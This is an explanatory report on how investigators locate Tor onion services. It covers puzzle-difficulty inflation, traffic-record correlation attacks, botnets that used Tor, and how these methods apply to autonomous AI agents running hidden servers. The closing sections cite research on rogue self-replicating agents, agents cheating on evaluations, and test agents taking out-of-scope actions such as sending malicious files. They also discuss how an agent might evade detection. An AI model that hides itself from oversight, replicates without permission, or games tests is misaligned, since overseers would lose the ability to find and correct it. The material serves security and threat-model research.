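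There is therefore a tradeoff in how strongly the service reacts to a short burst of requests. If it reacts strongly, an attacker can raise the difficulty with little effort, which researchers call inflation. If it reacts weakly, an attacker can use up its capacity in bursts without making the next burst harder, which they call congestion.

They express this with a function *b*(*a*). Here *a* is the share of the five-minute period during which the attacker sends requests at the full rate the service can answer, and *b* is the new difficulty divided by the difficulty of the puzzles he solved. The function rises from zero when there is no attack to a maximum, *g*, when the attack lasts the whole period. Resistance to congestion is the area under the curve, and resistance to inflation is the area between the curve and the maximum:

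`∫₀¹ b(a) da + ∫₀¹ (g − b(a)) da = g`

The two areas always add up to *g*, so a rule can gain one kind of resistance only by losing the other. If the difficulty rises in proportion to the length of the attack, each area is *g*/2. If the service reacts fully to the shortest burst, its resistance to congestion is *g* and its resistance to inflation is zero. The original rule is close to the second case.

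The proof is sound, but it is short because the definitions make each kind of resistance the complement of the other. It shows that no rule can be perfect at both, but not that every rule must be as easy to exploit as the original. The researchers' own repair is evidence that a much better compromise exists.

### Two proposed repairs

The researchers first tried five small changes to the original rule. Combining four of them raised the price of inflation to only $25.90, plus 50 cents an hour to maintain it. They then designed a new rule that averages the load over the whole period:

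`next difficulty = D × r / (t × s)`

*D* is the average difficulty of the requests the service answered, *r* is the number it answered per second, *t* is the number it aims to answer per second, and *s* is a setting that is normally 1. Suppose *t* is 250 and an attacker fills half the period with requests of difficulty 1,000. The service then averages 125 answered requests a second over the period, so the next difficulty is 1,000 × 125 / 250 = 500. A burst that lasts a tenth of the period would give a difficulty of only 100.

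Under this rule, an attacker would pay an estimated $383.10 an hour to inflate the difficulty to just above 10,000, which is 80 per cent of the price of a plain flood. An operator can raise *s* to 1.2 if inflated difficulty is the greater worry, which brings the attacker's cost to $459.70 an hour, or lower it to 0.8 if congestion is, which brings the cost to $306.50.

When the researchers repeated their inflation attacks against the new rule, the difficulty stayed at zero. During a plain flood, visitors waited only slightly longer than under the original rule. But the researchers did not adapt the attacks to the new rule, so the test shows only that the existing attacks no longer work. The claim that a new attack would also be expensive depends on their cost estimates.

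They reported the problem to Tor's developers in August 2024 and shared the attack programs with no one else. The developers designed a different rule, which *Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, 2025) proposed in April 2025. The rule is meant to give a request the same effect on the difficulty whenever it arrives. The service counts the requests that met the suggested difficulty and compares that count with the number it could have answered if it had been busy the whole time. If there were too many, it raises the difficulty by the old formula. If it had capacity to spare, it lowers the difficulty in proportion to that capacity instead of always cutting it by a third. The proposal also limits the difficulty to 10,000 and, when the queue is full, has the service discard the lowest-difficulty requests one at a time instead of half the queue at once.

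In the earlier example, the first update would again raise the difficulty from 20 to 40. The attacker's 75,000 requests would then equal the service's capacity, so the next update would raise the difficulty to 41. At that difficulty he could make only about 73,200 requests, 97.6 per cent of capacity, and the difficulty would return to 40. It would stay at 40 or 41 for as long as he kept up the flood, instead of swinging between 27 and 40.

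Aptekar-Cassels concludes that three of the four attack methods in the paper would fail against this rule. The fourth, which takes up a service's remaining capacity after the difficulty has risen, depends on how the older Tor program works and is outside the proposal's scope. Lee and colleagues still expect a service that resists inflation of the difficulty to be largely safe from the fourth method, because that method works only after the difficulty has become extreme. The proposal contains no measurements.

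### What Tor has released

The new rule is available in Arti, the newer version of the Tor program. Diziet (2025) announced it on 5 August in *Arti 1.4.6 is released*, saying it improves resistance to denial-of-service attacks.

C Tor, the older program, still seems to use the original rule. *tor daemon Changelog* covers every release from March to 13 November 2026 and lists no change to the rule, and Tor's specification still describes the original version. An operator who turns on puzzles in C Tor is therefore well protected from plain floods but probably still exposed to the $1.20 attack. No one has reported such an attack outside the researchers' tests.

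Services also have to keep up with changes to the network. In June 2026, *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* (ahf, 2026) announced that version 0.4.8, the first with puzzles, would stop working on the network, with a target date of 1 September. The warning was partly for people running an "older, perhaps not-so-well-maintained" onion service. When the developers enforced the change on 28 October, some programs running version 0.4.8 or earlier shut themselves down as soon as they received the new requirements. The developers relaxed those requirements a week later, but they no longer support the old versions. An ownerless service that nobody updates could go offline this way without being attacked.

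## Finding servers in sampled internet traffic records

An investigator who knows when an onion service was busy can also search an internet provider's traffic records for a machine that was busy at the same times. The provider only has to be somewhere between the server and its guard, so the investigator doesn't have to follow the service's circuits by watching one relay after another, as Constantinides (2026) had to in *I've Seen This IP*.

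### What the records contain

Routers from Cisco and other manufacturers can record summaries of the traffic passing through them. Cisco calls its version NetFlow, a name often used for all of them. A record gives the IP addresses and ports at both ends of a connection and the amount of data exchanged over a period, but none of the contents. Perry (2015) explains in *Padding for netflow record resolution reduction* that many internet providers collect these records for billing and to detect attacks and faults. Tor relay operators usually can't control how long their provider keeps the records or who gets copies.

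Large providers often have their routers examine only a sample of packets. Equipment vendors commonly recommend one in 1,000, and the router can report its totals every minute. At that rate, the router counts about 50 packets from a server that sends 50,000 in a minute, and usually none from a server that sends 300. The records therefore lose the exact timing of packets but still show roughly when a server was busy.

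Providers may be more willing to share these records than to let someone install monitoring equipment. A participant in a 2018 discussion on the Tor Project's mailing list knew of some providers that had refused such equipment as too intrusive and others that had handed over connection records.

Tor has a defence against unsampled records. By default, many routers start a new record when a connection has been silent for 15 seconds, so the records show when a user was active. Perry proposed that Tor send meaningless data, called padding, over an idle connection to a guard before it had been silent for ten seconds. Routers would then combine up to 30 minutes of activity in one record. Tor's developers adopted the change in 2017, according to the Tor Project's *Pad Tor connections to collapse netflow records*.

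Perry did not claim that padding would help against sampling. An idle connection carries about 11 padding packets a minute, so a router that samples one packet in 1,000 would record one about every 90 minutes. A provider that wants to trace Tor traffic can also have its routers report every minute.

### The 2014 attack on Tor users

In 2007, Murdoch and Zieliński showed in simulations that sampled records could link the two ends of a Tor connection. Chakravarty, Barbera and colleagues tried the idea on the live network in *On the Effectiveness of Traffic Analysis Against Anonymity Networks Using Flow Records* (2014). They wanted to find a visitor's IP address, and mentioned onion services only as another possible target.

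The researchers ran a web server in Spain and a Tor relay that served hundreds of people, and used their own computers in Texas, Belgium and Greece as the victims. In each trial, a victim connected through the relay and downloaded a large file for five to seven minutes, while the server changed the speed of the download every 20 or 30 seconds. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the records of everyone connected to the relay.

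| Source of records | Trials | Victim identified | Wrong person chosen | Nobody chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software on the relay | 90 | 76 | 4 | 10 |
| The institution's router | 90 | 71 | 6 | 13 |
| Two relays with about 1,500 users | 24 | 14 | 3 | 7 |

The first two rows together give the success rate of about 81 per cent that made the study famous. Some journalists reported this as the share of all Tor traffic that an attacker could trace. Chakravarty corrected them in a comment on the Tor Project's blog, saying it was a share of the experiments.

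### How false matches multiply

Roger Dingledine responded to the study in November 2014 in the Tor Project's *Traffic correlation using netflows*. He accepted that matching a handful of connections was easy, but doubted that the method would work among millions. The study reported a false positive rate of about 6 per cent. If this meant that 6 per cent of unrelated connections looked like a match, he wrote, a search through 100,000 connections would produce 6,000 false matches. Failing to account for the number of unrelated connections is known as the base rate fallacy.

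If each wrong candidate has a probability *p* of looking like a match, and there are *N* candidates including the right one, the expected number of false matches is:

`p × (N − 1)`

Dingledine correctly suspected that the paper used "false positive" in a different sense. Chakravarty and colleagues counted the trials in which the best match was the wrong person. This happened in 10 of the 180 trials with one relay. If about 1,000 people were connected each time and one stranger outscored the victim in each of those ten trials, then strangers outscored victims in 10 of 180,000 comparisons, or one in 18,000.

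At that rate, a search through 100,000 connections would produce five or six false matches instead of 6,000. The attack would still fail, because the chance that no stranger outscored the victim would be only 0.4 per cent. The Tor Project's argument was therefore right, although its example overstated the number of false matches by a factor of about a thousand.

The table applies the formula to a busy relay, to a later estimate of the number of busy onion services, and to the 2.5 million daily users that Tor had in 2015.

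| Chance that a wrong candidate matches | 1,000 candidates | 30,000 candidates | 2.5 million candidates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 in 100 | 60 | 1,800 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 18,000 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 139 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 2.5 |

An attacker can improve his chances by narrowing the list of candidate servers or by making his pattern less likely to match other traffic by chance. Both are easier if he is looking for an onion service.

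### Searching for a server instead of a visitor

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published three ways to locate an onion service using sampled traffic records. Two of the four researchers, Jinseo Lee and Min Suk Kang, had also found the flaw that lets attackers inflate Tor's puzzle difficulty.

Unlike Chakravarty's attacker, someone looking for an onion service doesn't have to lure anybody to a website, and he can keep connecting for weeks. He also has to consider only tens of thousands of busy services, rather than millions of users.

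The researchers assume that the attacker controls an internet provider's monitoring. He first lists the IP addresses that might belong to the service, then records how many sampled packets each one exchanges with Tor every minute. Finally, he compares each address's counts with what he knows about the service's activity.

Two of the attacks make this comparison with the Pearson correlation coefficient, *r*, a standard measure of whether two series of numbers rise and fall together:

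`r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)`

Here *xᵢ* is the attacker's own traffic in minute *i*, *yᵢ* is the candidate's packet count in the same minute, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. The result is 1 if the two series move together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

Suppose the attacker downloads in every other minute, which the table marks with a 1:

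| | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 | *r* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker's pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Machine A | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Machine B | 90 | 86 | 88 | 92 | 84 | 88 | −0.26 |

Machine A is a better match than the far busier Machine B because only A's traffic follows the pattern. The researchers used an hour of traffic. Six minutes is weak evidence, because a few random changes could produce a high score.

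### Downloading in an on-off pattern

For the simplest attack, the researchers set up an onion service with a 10 GB file. They downloaded it for 60 seconds, stopped for 60 seconds, and repeated this for about a day. Meanwhile, five automated visitors clicked through a copy of Wikipedia on the same service. They made about nine requests a minute, enough to put the service among the 20 busiest of the 3,140 ranked in an earlier study.

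The researchers needed real Tor traffic to hide their server among, so they ran a guard and recorded sampled packet counts for the machines that connected to it. They stored the machines' addresses only in disguised form. The Tor Research Safety Board, which advises on the risks of such studies, approved the plan after four rounds of revision. The researchers ended up with 12,041 candidate recordings, each an hour long, including those from the target and another test service.

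The right recording had the highest correlation in all 97 one-hour windows. Its score ranged from 0.72 to 0.98, and no wrong candidate scored above 0.68. The attack also worked in all 29 windows after the researchers moved the service to a rented Amazon server in Virginia.

The 97 windows overlap and come from three runs, and the 12,041 hour-long recordings come from only about 1,200 day-long ones, so these results are less varied than they appear. The test still shows that sampling doesn't hide a strong, regular pattern, even on a busy service.

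In simulations with 10,000 other services, an hour was enough to locate the target if the attacker's downloads equalled its average background traffic. With a tenth of that volume, the attack succeeded every time if it ran for a week. The attacker can also search for several services at once by giving each a different on-off pattern. In a ten-hour simulation, the program correctly located all 50 targets.

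### Sending only connection requests

Some onion services, such as chat servers or programs that control other machines, have no files to download and may not even have a web page. They must still answer connection requests so that strangers can reach them, and Lee and colleagues used those requests to create the pattern.

They sent an average of 15 requests a minute, again alternating between a minute of activity and a minute of silence. The requests are small, but the service exchanges more data when it handles them. The right recording ranked first among the 12,041 candidates in 96 of 98 windows, and in all 27 windows on the Amazon server.

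Sending more requests made the attack less effective. At an average of 1,383 requests a minute, it found the server in only 13 of 96 windows. The service became overloaded and stopped processing new requests for long periods, 15.6 hours on average, so its traffic no longer followed the attacker's pattern. The attack's average rate, about 23 requests a second, was less than a tenth of the 250 a second that Tor's flood defence allows by default.

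This attack probably matters most for an ownerless service. CARONTE could test only websites, but 15 requests a minute would work against any program with a public onion address. The requests would also be hard to distinguish from those of ordinary visitors. Turning on Tor's client puzzles made no difference in the tests, because there were too few requests to activate them.

The match is less reliable if the attacker doesn't know whether the server is on his list, because the program always finds a best match, even when the right server is missing. In the download test, he could have rejected anything below 0.70 without losing a correct match. In the request test, the right server sometimes scored as low as 0.15 and a wrong one as high as 0.65, so no cut-off would have worked in a single hour.

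### Puzzle difficulty as a leak

The third attack sends nothing to the service. It works when somebody else is flooding the service and the operator has turned on client puzzles. Anyone with the onion address can read the current puzzle difficulty in the service's descriptor. The Tor Project suggests collecting these values from outside to study floods.

Published difficulty shows roughly how busy the service is, but it doesn't rise and fall in step with traffic, partly because the service updates it only every five minutes. Lee and colleagues checked whether a machine's traffic could have caused the changes in difficulty, instead of calculating a correlation.

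In one of their recordings, traffic surged from 3:24 to 3:28, and the difficulty rose from 22 to 46 at about 3:29. The difficulty should likewise fall after a quiet period. If the difficulty is above zero but the machine has hardly any traffic, the program rejects the match.

Two quirks of Tor's software provide further clues. A service applies changes in puzzle difficulty of less than 15 per cent internally but doesn't publish them. Visitors and attackers then solve puzzles that are slightly too easy, and the service delays their requests. Traffic can stay low for more than an hour. When the service next replaces the random seed for its puzzles, usually after 105 to 120 minutes, it also publishes the correct difficulty, and traffic jumps.

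The program combines these clues in a score:

`score = 0.15A + 0.05B + 0.37C + 0.57D`

*A* is the number of times heavy traffic came before a rise in difficulty, and *B* is the number of times light traffic came before a fall. *C* is the number of stretches of moderate traffic with unchanged difficulty, divided by the number of five-minute periods with moderate traffic. *D* is the number of times traffic at least doubled when the seed changed. The program rejects scores below 1.22. For example, a pair with *A* = 5, *B* = 4, *C* = 0.5 and *D* = 3 would score 2.8.

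The researchers flooded eight of their own services in seven runs of about 25 hours. They discarded one faulty recording and treated the other 55 as separate services under attack at the same time. The program matched all 55 onion addresses to the right machines when the floods began at different times, but only 53 when the researchers used just the hours in which every flood was already under way. In those hours, two machines had traffic too similar to tell apart.

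In another test, the researchers left some of the right machines off the list. The program made no false matches, though it missed a few correct ones when the floods coincided. The results did not change when the researchers added the real traffic from the guard and 10,000 simulated services that were not under attack.

Perfect scores here are weaker evidence than in the download test. The researchers chose the formula's weights using the same 55 pairs of recordings, varying only which part of the traffic the provider could see. All the floods came from one attack program. A real service with different hardware, under a different kind of flood, might need other weights. The method also correctly matched eight more pairs recorded on Amazon's network, which suggests it does not depend on the original location.

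The attacker also has to wait for a flood. From 30 May to 2 November 2025, the researchers checked twelve well-known services with puzzles turned on. Five had a difficulty above zero at least once, but only two showed clear changes. A provider that monitors continuously can wait. Turning on puzzles protects visitors during a flood but gives such a provider a way to find the server.

All three attacks depend on access to the descriptor, so Tor's restricted discovery mode would stop outsiders from using them against a service with a fixed group of users.

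### How much one provider can see

The method works only for a provider that carries the server's traffic. To estimate how often a provider would carry it, Lee and colleagues simulated the routes between 77,787 independently run networks and the networks that contain Tor guards. Fourteen very large providers, which connect many of the others, could observe an average of 73,774 of the 77,787 networks, or 95 per cent. The average for the 600 best-placed medium-sized providers was 89 per cent.

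The researchers didn't know where onion services are, so they assumed that each network hosted exactly one. But services cluster at hosting companies; in Operation Onymous, 129 were seized from one Bulgarian company. A large provider could therefore see more services than estimated, or fewer if those companies send their Tor traffic over other routes.

The simulation also counted a provider as able to observe the service if it carried traffic in only one direction, since data can take one route to the guard and another back. This assumption is reasonable because, in the tests, traffic leaving the server was enough to find it every time in the download attack, and traffic arriving at the server was enough in all but two windows.

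The simulation calculated routes from each network to all the networks with guards, but a real service uses only one or a few guards. The description suggests that a single visible route was enough to include a network. If so, the 95 per cent is closer to the share of services a provider might be able to see than to the share it sees on a given day. The researchers say they meant the figure to test feasibility, not to count vulnerable services.

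Monitoring so many machines would require few resources. The researchers started from an estimate of 600,000 onion addresses and assumed that the busiest 5 per cent, or 30,000, were worth watching. Sampled counts for 30,000 machines would need about 516 MB of storage a day. In their test, a router that costs about $40,000 monitored 100,000 addresses without dropping packets. Comparing an hour's pattern with 30,000 candidates took less than a minute on one processor core.

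The provider would still have to separate busy servers from ordinary Tor users to get a list that short. A quiet service, such as one that only a few programs contact, might not be among the busiest 5 per cent.

### Does this answer the false-match objection?

The new results largely resolve the 2014 objection for busy onion services. In the download test, no wrong candidate outscored the server in about 1.17 million comparisons (97 × 12,040). If the comparisons were independent, the rate of false matches would probably be below one in 390,000, and a search through 30,000 candidates would produce fewer than 0.08 false matches on average. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons reuse the same machines and runs.

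In the request attack, a wrong candidate ranked first in 2 of 98 windows. With 30,000 candidates instead of 12,041, one would expect about five such errors. But the attacker can repeat the test with a new pattern each time. If a wrong machine's ordinary traffic happens to resemble one pattern, it is unlikely to resemble the next, while the right server should rank near the top each time.

Police can also check the best few matches by seeing whether the service disappears when a machine goes offline, as happened with Freedom Hosting. The 2014 calculation counted every false match as a failure, but for police with a short list, a false match may mean only an extra request to a hosting company.

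The objection still holds for attempts to identify any one of millions of Tor users. Even at one false match in 390,000 comparisons, 2.5 million candidates would produce about six false matches. The puzzle attack has a similar problem if a provider compares 30,000 services with 30,000 machines, because one false match in a million would mean 900 wrong pairs out of 900 million. The researchers found no false matches in their enlarged test, but only their own services in it were under attack.

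Coarser sampling weakens the attacks, though not equally. The table shows the number of correct matches, using simultaneous floods for the puzzle attack.

| Packets sampled | Downloads (of 97) | Connection requests (of 98) | Puzzle difficulty (of 55) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 500 | 97 | 96 | 54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 96 | 53 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 97 | 93 | 46 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 93 | 65 | 34 |

Nobody has shown that these attacks work at a real provider. Lee and colleagues located only their own services, and they calculated the packet counts from recorded traffic rather than taking them from a router. Real routers may group or delay the data differently, as Chakravarty and colleagues found in 2014.

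Police are also not known to have located an onion service with these methods. In the German drug-market case, traffic measurements reportedly led investigators to a data centre, but finding it did not require them to match a particular onion address.

### Which defences helped

Lee and colleagues first tried obfs4, a Tor tool for getting around censorship that disguises the size and timing of packets. It had no effect, because small changes to individual packets disappear when a router adds up a minute's traffic. The download attack succeeded in all 31 windows, and the puzzle attack matched all eight services.

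A service sees all its own traffic, not just a sample, so it could instead watch for suspicious patterns. It can recognise a pattern it already knows, but the attacker chooses the pattern and the time, and can spread weak signals over a week or a month. The researchers concluded that detection would catch conspicuous attacks but miss these slow ones.

They then tried to make the published difficulty less revealing. Removing the two quirks in Tor's software was not enough, because the basic link between traffic and difficulty remained. Updating the difficulty once an hour would reveal less but slow the response to floods, so they did not test it. They tested two other changes, both after removing the quirks.

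| Published difficulty | Correct matches, separate floods | Correct matches, simultaneous floods | Correct among accepted matches, some machines missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 55 of 55 | 53 of 55 | 28 of 28 |
| Random amount up to 30 added | 52 of 55 | 42 of 55 | 26 of 26 |
| Rounded up to a multiple of 15 | 50 of 54 | 31 of 54 | 28 of 40 |

The last column is for separate floods and a sample of 40. Random additions did little there, partly because the frequent updates created a new clue. They sometimes left directory relays with different difficulties, and the confusion reduced traffic in a recognisable way.

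Rounding worked better. The attacker still found most of the right machines, but 12 of the 40 matches he accepted were wrong. Rounding would add an average of 0.14 seconds on a slow phone, which visitors would hardly notice. The start of a flood still gave the attacker a strong clue, so the researchers suggest that services also publish a false difficulty at random times when nobody is attacking them.

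It is unclear whether rounding would help during a severe flood. In the published examples, the difficulty was mostly in the tens, where rounding to multiples of 15 hides a lot. But one real service the researchers observed had a difficulty between 1,000 and 12,000, where the same rounding would hide almost nothing. The steps would probably have to grow with the difficulty.

They also suggest that a service change its IP address regularly and whenever it detects suspicious traffic, but they did not test this. The new address would have to be in a substantially different range, because a careful provider could track a block of addresses. An ownerless service could do this only if its creator had automated it or if the program could arrange new hosting itself.

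Aptekar-Cassels's proposed new rule for setting puzzle difficulty does not address the leak, because difficulty would still depend on load. A provider could probably adapt the matching program to the new rule.

Lee and colleagues first reported their findings to Tor's security team on 6 June 2025, and the team acknowledged the report and asked questions within a week. The researchers sent the team further data and code in June 2026 and the current version of the paper on 10 September, and said they planned to publish. The team had not objected by 16 October. The researchers have not published the attack programs because they could be used immediately against other people's services.

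## What this means for botnets and AI agents that rely on Tor

Botnets have used onion services since at least 2012. A botnet is a group of computers that somebody has infected with malicious software and controls remotely. The infected computers, or bots, contact a control server for orders, usually without their owners noticing. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, could use Tor in much the same way. Botnets are therefore useful evidence of what happens when unattended software relies on Tor.

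### Skynet's control servers

In 2012, most botnets had control servers at ordinary internet addresses. Security companies could ask hosting companies to switch the servers off, or registrars to point the domain names at a harmless machine. The operator of a botnet called Skynet tried to prevent both by running all its control servers as onion services. Rapid7's *Skynet, a Tor-powered botnet straight from Reddit* (2012) estimates that the botnet had 12,000 to 15,000 bots, which stole banking passwords, mined bitcoin and flooded other people's servers. Each bot also set up its own onion service, which let the operator send traffic through that machine.

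The malware had to contain the onion addresses it used, so anyone with a copy could extract them. Rapid7's researchers found 20 addresses. They then monitored the chat channel where the bots received orders and saw the malware's author direct attacks at a server in the Netherlands. They also found seven servers, two of them still active, that gave the bots mining work from ordinary IP addresses that Tor did not hide.

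Although Rapid7 called the design almost cost-free, its author had written on Reddit that he paid his server bills once a month, so at least one hosting company must have had payment records.

German police carried out raids on 3 December 2013 and arrested two people suspected of using modified malware to generate bitcoins worth nearly $1 million. The Hacker News' *Alleged Skynet Botnet creator arrested* (2013) identified the malware as Skynet. MalwareTech's *Infamous Skynet Botnet Author Allegedly Arrested* (2013) could not confirm the connection, but reported that Skynet's author had stopped tweeting and that people who had worked closely with him said he was under arrest.

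### Mevade and the overload of 2013

Mevade, also called Sefnit, a botnet several hundred times as large, moved to Tor in August 2013. It made money mainly through click fraud, in which bots generate fake clicks on advertisements. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues, 2014) estimates that dormant installers began receiving orders to add Tor around 19 August, and that more than four million new clients joined in just over two weeks. *Protecting Tor from botnet abuse in the long term* (Hopper, 2013) reports that Tor's daily users rose from under one million to nearly six million in three weeks.

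The Tor Project's *How to handle millions of new Tor clients*, posted that September, attributed the growth to a botnet because no large software company had announced it was distributing Tor. Busy relays were receiving rendezvous requests many times a second, but the relays that carry traffic to ordinary websites saw no significant growth, so the new clients were probably contacting an onion service. Fox-IT's *Large botnet cause of recent Tor network overload* (2013) identified the botnet, which had previously used ordinary web connections.

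The bots sent little data, but each connection to the control server required at least three circuits. Relays ran short of processing power because they had to do a key exchange for every step of every circuit. Failed attempts added to the load. If each key exchange fails with probability *p*, and a client starts again from the beginning after a failure, Hopper calculates that a three-relay circuit takes this many key exchanges on average:

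`(p² − 3p + 3) / (1 − p)³`

A client needs 3 attempts to add relays to build a three-relay circuit if none fail. If 5 per cent of attempts fail and the client starts over after each failure, the average rises to 3.3. At 30 per cent, the worst failure rate that Hopper reports for the stable version of Tor, it is 6.4, so failures caused by overloaded relays more than doubled the work of building a circuit. If clients kept the part of the circuit that had succeeded, the average would be 3 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate, or 4.3 at 30 per cent.

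Tor's developers responded with a release that prioritized a newer type of key exchange, which takes less computation, over the older type the bots were using. The time to download a 50 KiB file, which had doubled from 1.5 to 3 seconds, fell to about 2 seconds by late September. The change worked partly because the bots ran an older version of Tor. The developers did not know whether the botnet's operator would update the bots.

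Hopper also considered finding the control server by disabling its guards until it chose a cooperating guard, much as Jansen and colleagues later described. He warned that this would be difficult to organise without disrupting the network further, and that a botnet with millions of machines could retaliate and easily bring down Tor. He proposed limiting how many circuits each client could build through its guard. In a simulation with 20 relays, 200 ordinary clients and 500 bots, the limit restored performance to nearly what it had been without the botnet.

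### How Mevade left Tor

Removing Mevade from a computer left behind its Tor client, which stayed connected and did not update itself. In October 2013, after consulting Tor's developers, Microsoft began removing the Tor service that Mevade had installed. Batchelder and colleagues explain that Microsoft's security software stopped the service from running but did not uninstall Tor or prevent people from using it. The Daily Dot reported that Tor had lost two million users by October as Mevade's clients disappeared.

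The Mevade botnet used Tor for about eight months. In April 2014, its remaining bots switched to SSH, a common protocol for encrypted remote connections, according to Facebook researchers cited in Europol's *Sefnit and Click Fraud* (2014).

Moving to Tor also drew attention to the people behind Mevade. Trend Micro's *On the Actors Behind MEVADE/SEFNIT* says they kept a low profile until August 2013, when the jump in Tor users alerted security companies. Trend Micro found infections in 68 countries but almost none in Israel, where the number of Tor users also stayed roughly flat. It attributed the malware to iBario, an Israeli adware company, mainly because a repository containing Mevade's code was at an IP address in a block the company owned. Trend Micro had begun investigating before the move to Tor and already knew some of the people involved, so the jump in Tor users did not by itself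 identify them.

### Kimwolf's search for a backup

In February 2026, Kimwolf, a botnet of millions of television boxes, routers and other household devices, repeated Mevade's mistake on I2P, an anonymity network whose users relay one another's traffic. The botnet's operators tried to connect 700,000 bots to I2P, which normally has 15,000 to 20,000 devices a day, its founder told KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Many users could no longer connect. The operators wrote on Discord that they had disrupted the network by accident.

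Benjamin Brundage, whose company tracks the botnet, said its operators were also testing Tor as a backup way to control it. KrebsOnSecurity had seen no reports of widespread disruption on Tor.

In March, US, Canadian and German authorities dismantled infrastructure behind Kimwolf and three other botnets. US investigators seized domains and virtual servers, KrebsOnSecurity reported. In May, Canadian police arrested an Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of operating Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity had named him in February after he allegedly launched attacks and harassment campaigns against its author and a security researcher.

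### Hosting on Tor and connecting through it

The Kimwolf bots that tried Tor may not have run onion services. A program that only connects through Tor, like a visitor, has no onion address, so an investigator cannot look up its introduction points or send it requests. It can also disconnect when it has nothing to do. A program that hosts an onion service has to stay online and answer requests from strangers, which makes several of the tracing methods possible.

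A program that connects to an onion service still leaves evidence on the machine it runs on. Microsoft's *Crypto clipper uses Tor worm like propagation for persistence control* (2026) describes malware that has spread through USB drives since February 2026. It steals cryptocurrency passwords and replaces payment addresses that users copy. The malware carries a renamed copy of Tor, starts it in a hidden window and waits about a minute for it to connect. It then contacts an onion service for instructions, which can include new code to run.

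A company cannot stop this malware by blocking the control server's IP address, because the infected machine never contacts that address directly. Microsoft recommends looking for suspicious behaviour instead, such as scripts that start unexpected programs, take screenshots or connect to port 9050 on the same machine, where Tor accepts traffic. The same approach should work for an AI agent on a company's computers if the company records which programs run and what they connect to.

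The malware also sends its control server each infected machine's identification number and information about its location. Anyone who took over that server could count the victims and learn roughly where they were, even though Tor hid their IP addresses. An agent that reports to a central service could reveal similar details about its copies.

### Research on self-replicating AI agents

In 2023, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an agent would need to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and cope with new problems. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined how agents with these abilities might multiply and cause harm. METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of such agents. It still considered measuring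 agents' general autonomy a higher priority than a test threshold specific to this threat.

That conclusion is compatible with the many successful searches for onion services, because finding one server is much easier than finding every copy of a program. If investigators have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each machine, their chance of finding all of them is 12 per cent for 20 machines (0.9²⁰) and about 0.5 per cent for 50. In practice, the copies would probably share software, so one leak could expose many of them, and a seized machine might contain the addresses of others.

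METR has since studied whether AI agents could run without permission inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the 2026 results, including the finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks. An unauthorised agent inside a company would not need a hidden server to begin with. The company already knows where its computers are, so the hard part would be noticing the agent.

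The UK's AI Security Institute has tested agents with access to the live internet. Scientific American reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Seventeen of these actions came from runs of one model, Mythos 5. Some agents contacted real people with malicious files, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The agents had not escaped, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

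Abandoned accounts are useful to investigators even if no human created them, because the account provider may have log-in records. These tests show that agents can leave such evidence, but they don't show how well an agent could run a hidden server. The evidence on locating onion services comes from cases involving human operators and botnets, so applying it to AI agents is an inference.

### Which methods still work without an owner

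Most ways of locating a server depend on the machine, its software or its traffic. The table compares a service that a person runs with one that a program runs alone.

| Method | A person runs the service | A program runs it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking software | The person may notice the leak and fix it | The leak remains unless the program can find and fix it |
| Hosting records | Lead to the machine and often to a customer | Lead to the machine, perhaps under a false or stolen identity |
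| Payments | May lead to a person through a bank or currency exchange | May lead to the account or wallet that keeps the machine running |
| Personal slips | Include boasts, reused email addresses and log-ins from home | Mostly disappear, but the program may reuse accounts |
| Surveillance, informants and arrest | Work mainly on people with goods to ship or partners who may talk | Work only on people who help the program |
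| Hostile relays | Have more chances the longer the service runs | Work the same way, perhaps for longer because nobody plans to close the service |
| Tracing a circuit | Requires access to traffic at several relays | Requires the same access |
| Sampled traffic records | Require a provider that carries the server's traffic | Require the same provider |

Surveillance, physical searches and co-conspirators supplied none of the leads to operators in Tippe and Tippe's cases, so investigators would lose less than it may seem if there were nobody to watch or arrest. But the study counted clues that identified people, so its figures are only a rough guide to finding machines. Some of the metadata that identified operators would be useless if no person had ever logged in.

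Without a suspect, police also have fewer options after finding the server. They cannot seize a laptop that is logged in to the site, as Thai police did with AlphaBay's founder, or offer anyone a plea agreement in return for passwords. They can still have the hosting company disconnect the server.

Police who copy the server may also get the private key that controls its onion address. If the server runs a botnet or a group of agents, taking over the address could be more useful to police than shutting the server down, because machines configured to use the address would keep connecting to it. However, the police would not see those machines' IP addresses, and could control the machines only if they accepted commands without further proof of identity.

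### Fewer mistakes, but more exposure

An AI agent might avoid many of the mistakes that have exposed human operators, because it has no personal email address to reuse and no reason to boast about its work. A capable agent could also keep its service better maintained than most other ownerless services by installing Tor updates, checking pages for leaks and restarting the server after a crash.

If agents did this reliably, investigators would lose some of their best clues. But an agent can fix only the problems it recognises, and copies of the same agent are likely to repeat the same mistakes. A flaw in the agent's standard setup could therefore expose every copy, while a human operator's slip usually exposes one service.

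Careful configuration also gives little protection against someone who can observe the server's traffic. Lee and colleagues suggest that a provider looking for onion services first discard addresses that use Tor only briefly and sporadically. A server that uses Tor around the clock would not be discarded, even if the agent running it had made no mistakes.

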